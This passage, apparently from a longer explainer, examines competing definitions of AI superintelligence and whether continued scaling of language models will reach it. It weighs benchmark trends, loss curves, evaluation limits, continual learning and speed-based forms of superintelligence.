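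Some lawmakers set a much lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill, defines superintelligence to include any AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most writers would call the first kind of system artificial general intelligence (AGI). But a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence", which would exclude a system that only matches it.

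President Trump's executive order of September 2026 sets no capability threshold for superintelligence. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of AI and applies the new name to everything US law already calls AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The existing legal definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make predictions or recommendations for goals set by people, which probably includes spam filters. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Representative Ted Lieu replied that Congress would keep the term for frontier models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

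Company statements vary too. OpenAI has long defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Most" is a weaker requirement than "virtually all", and the definition leaves out unpaid work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but "1000x smarter" has no clear meaning on any existing measure of AI.

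### A threshold on every task, a trend on some

Apart from the political definitions and OpenAI's, these thresholds all require superhuman performance on nearly every kind of task. A capability index summarises performance only on the tasks someone has tested. An AI can therefore score well on an index without meeting such a threshold, as in this invented example, where each number is the AI's lead over the best humans.

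| Kind of task | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | +1 | +5 |
| Programming | 0 | +4 |
| Freelance design | −2 | −1 |
| Leading a research project | −3 | −3 |
| Average | −1 | +1.25 |

The AI's average score passes the human level while it still does worse than humans at half the tasks. Superintelligence depends on its lowest score, and its score for research leadership hasn't changed. Extrapolating the average would therefore give the wrong date for superintelligence. Forecasting the date is harder still because nobody has measured most kinds of work and the indices don't show the level of the best humans.

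A loss curve, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is even less useful for finding the threshold. By 2019, GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting the next token of ordinary text, although it struggled to write a coherent page.

Average loss also gives little weight to rare abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on the ability to plan a research project, and learning to do this lowers a model's loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. Its average loss then falls by only 0.0004. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.032, which is 80 times as much. A decisive ability could therefore appear without visibly changing the loss curve.

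Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and this is a fair description of the record. OpenAI has now made such a prediction, forecasting transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If it proves right, the loss curve would be more useful than it has been. But the forecast is based on what happened at earlier losses, and "transformative" is too vague for us to know whether a model at 0.69 would surpass people at nearly everything.

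### The argument from scaling

The case that continued scaling leads to superintelligence needs four premises:

1. Training compute and the efficiency of methods keep growing.
2. As they grow, loss keeps falling and scores keep rising.
3. The improvement covers every ability that superintelligence requires.
4. No ceiling on those abilities lies below the superhuman range.

If all four premises hold for long enough, AI passes the threshold. The premises don't imply how long that takes, so someone who expects superintelligence within a few years also has to show that the remaining distance is short. Premise 4 is stronger than the claim that progress never stops. For example, a score that gains 8 points, then 4, then 2, and so on rises forever but never gains more than 16 points in total.

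Premise 1 has good support for the next few years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and the efficiency of methods 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective compute about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of three. The 4.6-year estimate may be optimistic, since part of the efficiency gain has depended on growing budgets for experiments.

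Premise 2 is also well supported, at least for tasks that resemble current tests. But high scores on such tests can't establish superhuman ability by themselves. In the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark results, accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. On a test with an answer key, 100% means the model agrees with the people who wrote the key. To find out whether it can do better than they can, evaluators need unsolved problems and a way to recognise good solutions.

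### Is the improvement broad enough?

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. Progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents worked on the central question of a high-quality, unpublished AI paper, so they could not look up the answer. The unpublished paper's own authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both of their papers.

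Two papers are a small sample, and the agents date from July 2026 or earlier. The split between engineering and research is still informative, because we would expect it if training on checkable tasks had mainly improved the checkable parts of the work.

Epoch AI makes a narrower claim, that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to check. Every ability could still be improving, but at different speeds. The steep rise in success on paid freelance projects suggests this is more likely than a fixed barrier. If every ability is improving, premise 3 can still be true, but the slowest ability will determine when AI passes the threshold.

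Developers are also trying to make open-ended work easier to grade. *Into the Unknown* (2026) collects 15 open research problems from 10 scientists in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None has a reference answer, so the scientists specify which follow-up questions are worth pursuing, and a rubric records what they would accept as a good answer. Such rubrics could in principle be used as rewards in training. However, someone must first do part of the research by choosing the question and describing a good answer.

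A rubric written by people also becomes less useful as a model surpasses them. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. AI might stop improving, or improve in the wrong direction, unless developers find feedback that works for general abilities beyond human level. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys possible sources of such feedback, including signals from the environment and judgements by other models. It concludes that learning without direct human supervision "neither constitutes general intelligence nor guarantees reliable capability growth".

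### Does human text set a ceiling?

A common objection to premise 4 is that a model trained to imitate human writing can at best write like a human. The training loss rewards a model for predicting what the author wrote, including the author's mistakes, and not for giving a better answer than the author did.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it, though. A textbook might print a large number followed by its prime factors. The author could have started with the factors and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the number to predict the rest. Someone who reports the result of an experiment only had to observe it, while the model has to work it out. Low loss on such passages would require abilities that the authors lacked, although no scaling law implies that models will achieve such low loss.

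Reinforcement learning weakens the objection further, because it rewards right answers, including ones no person has found. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed the best players. Sceptics could reasonably answer that board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and that research mathematics was still beyond AI.

The results of 2026 showed that, at least in mathematics, human text did not cap AI at what humans had already achieved. Examples from Genewein and colleagues include an AI proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, with an outside force acting on it, can develop a singularity in finite time. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single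 batch. No training text contained these proofs.

It could still limit AI in another way. In all these cases, people had posed the problem using concepts people had invented, and the rules of logic determined what counted as success. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", in which a system trained mainly on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. By analogy, a model trained only on physics written before 1900 might solve every open problem in classical mechanics but never arrive at quantum theory. A proof of an old conjecture is weak evidence about whether AI faces this barrier, unless the proof needs a major new concept.

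Theory doesn't put a ceiling near the human level either. One formal measure of general intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, is

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over all tasks that a computer could simulate. V is the system's expected reward on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves the task's weight. The system with the highest possible score is far more capable than any human, but computers can only approximate it. The theory therefore allows for systems well above human level, but it doesn't show whether larger language models can reach that level.

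Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau at the human level unlikely, especially for groups of AI systems. Computers can gain speed and memory, copy themselves exactly and share what one copy has learned. More hardware increases all these advantages. Premise 4 is therefore plausible, and the evidence for it is strongest in fields where success is easy to define.

### Do models need new ideas?

Today's models learn only during training, so a model's parameters are the same after its thousandth task as after its first, unless its developer trains it again. An employee keeps learning on the job, and by her second year she knows the clients, the old mistakes and the undocumented quirks of the company's software.

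Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview that language models are a dead end for this reason. He said they imitate people instead of pursuing goals in the world and learning from the results. His view carries extra weight because he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay often quoted in favour of scaling, which says that general methods that use more computation win in the long run but not that predicting human text is the right method.

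Yuan and Chua (2026) similarly argue in *Situation Perception* that superintelligence requires a system that can simulate possible worlds, revise those simulations and act on them. They think this takes abstract prediction, long-term compressed memory and active learning guided by goals, and that current language models are still incomplete in these respects.

Developers have partial substitutes for lasting learning. A model can keep notes in files and search them later, and its developer can train a successor on the records of its work. A note can easily record that a client wants invoices in euros, but it is less clear that notes can store the judgement people acquire through practice. If developers make lasting learning work, AI would gain more from it than a person does, because every copy could receive what one copy learned. Time horizons on self-contained tasks have kept growing without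 it, but those are the tasks where months of experience with one employer matter least.

Other prominent researchers think scaling needs to be combined with new ideas. In November 2025, Sutskever said that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and that models still generalise much worse than people. He said scaling current methods would keep producing improvements, but something important would still be missing. He therefore accepted premise 2 but rejected premise 3. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company that develops world models, which learn from video and other sensory data how their surroundings change.

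In a survey the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

These opinions all predate the mathematics results of 2026, and AI researchers had expected such results to take decades. That is a reason to give less weight to their confidence about what current methods can't do. But the opinions shouldn't be dismissed, because the same objection appears in newer work by people with good reason to be optimistic. Genewein and colleagues, writing from inside a leading developer, report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach will not reach even human-level AGI. They say the missing parts include continual learning, nearly unlimited working memory and more robust decisions in interactive settings.

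They expect researchers to develop some of these through "evolutions" of the present approach, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture. Continual learning might come from a dozen modest improvements to memory and retraining, in which case progress would continue without a breakthrough. If it came from one new method that raised performance well above its trend, the sceptics would have been right that scaling wasn't enough, even if superintelligence soon followed. We can't distinguish these cases by extending the trend.

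### Two hard cases

In late 2026, the best AI could, roughly speaking, prove famous theorems but failed most paid freelance projects. A system like this is not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, because freelance work covers too many domains to count as an exception to "virtually all". On the Levels of AGI scale, it could be superhuman as a narrow mathematical system but rank much lower as a general one.

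Any single human would also fail most of the projects, because each is judged against a professional's work and few people could meet that standard in more than one or two fields. The system may therefore be more broadly capable than any one person but still worse than the relevant specialist at most of the work. Bostrom's wording is ambiguous about which comparison to make, but the system does not qualify as superintelligent under a definition that compares AI with the best human at each task.

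It might still fall under the Sanders–Casar bill, depending on what counts as a broad range. A system can also be dangerous without being superintelligent in any general sense. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that superiority in a few strategic domains would be enough.

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence: speed, which works like a faster human; collective, which works like a large group; and quality, which does what humans can't. A system that equals the best experts at everything and surpasses them only in speed and number of copies would have the first two. *Human ≠ AGI* treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, but it uses AGI to mean a system with abilities that humans lack, which could achieve all three forms. A system that only equals the best experts in quality would fall short of that.

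A weaker definition of superintelligence would include an expert-level system. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls an AGI superhuman if it beats a representative human player in at least one game, never loses to one, and never plays in a way that experts judge below average. An expert-level system would meet this definition if one of the games were timed, because it could win on speed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a higher minimum of a large number of AI systems running at 100 times human speed, each much more capable than the top expert.

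Genewein and colleagues place a single expert-level system between AGI and superintelligence. But they find it hard to deny that millions of much faster copies would amount to superintelligence, even if each copy were only at the human level. Their threshold for superintelligence involves the work of ten thousand experts over ten years, or 100,000 years of labour. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do as much in one year.

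The hardware for this already exists. If ten tokens a second matches the pace of one expert, the thousand fast copies would produce a million tokens a second. For a model with 500 billion active parameters, that takes 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, which about 2,500 H100 chips can deliver at the efficiency typical of training. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, but even 25,000 chips would be less than 2% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Running a single copy that fast may be harder than running many slower ones.

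However, AI copies that do as much work as a group of people may not achieve as much. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far identical copies can gain this benefit. If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time, but only 60% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. Fast copies also have to wait for experiments in the physical world, so they could not finish a ten-year clinical trial in one year.

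| Definition | Proves theorems but fails most freelance projects | Surpasses experts only in speed and copies |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No | Yes, in the speed and collective forms |
| Levels of AGI, level 5 | Only as a narrow system | Only if speed counts as performance |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | Yes, if the copies together beat large groups of experts |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No | No |
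| *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* | No | Yes, if some tasks reward speed |
| Sanders and Casar | Possibly | Yes |
| Trump's executive order | Yes | Yes |

The second system makes premise 4 easier to satisfy. If speed and numbers count, no individual model has to exceed the best humans in quality, so a ceiling at the expert level would not prevent superintelligence. Premise 3 is no easier to satisfy, because running a million copies of a model that can't choose good research questions would speed up the research without improving the choice of questions.
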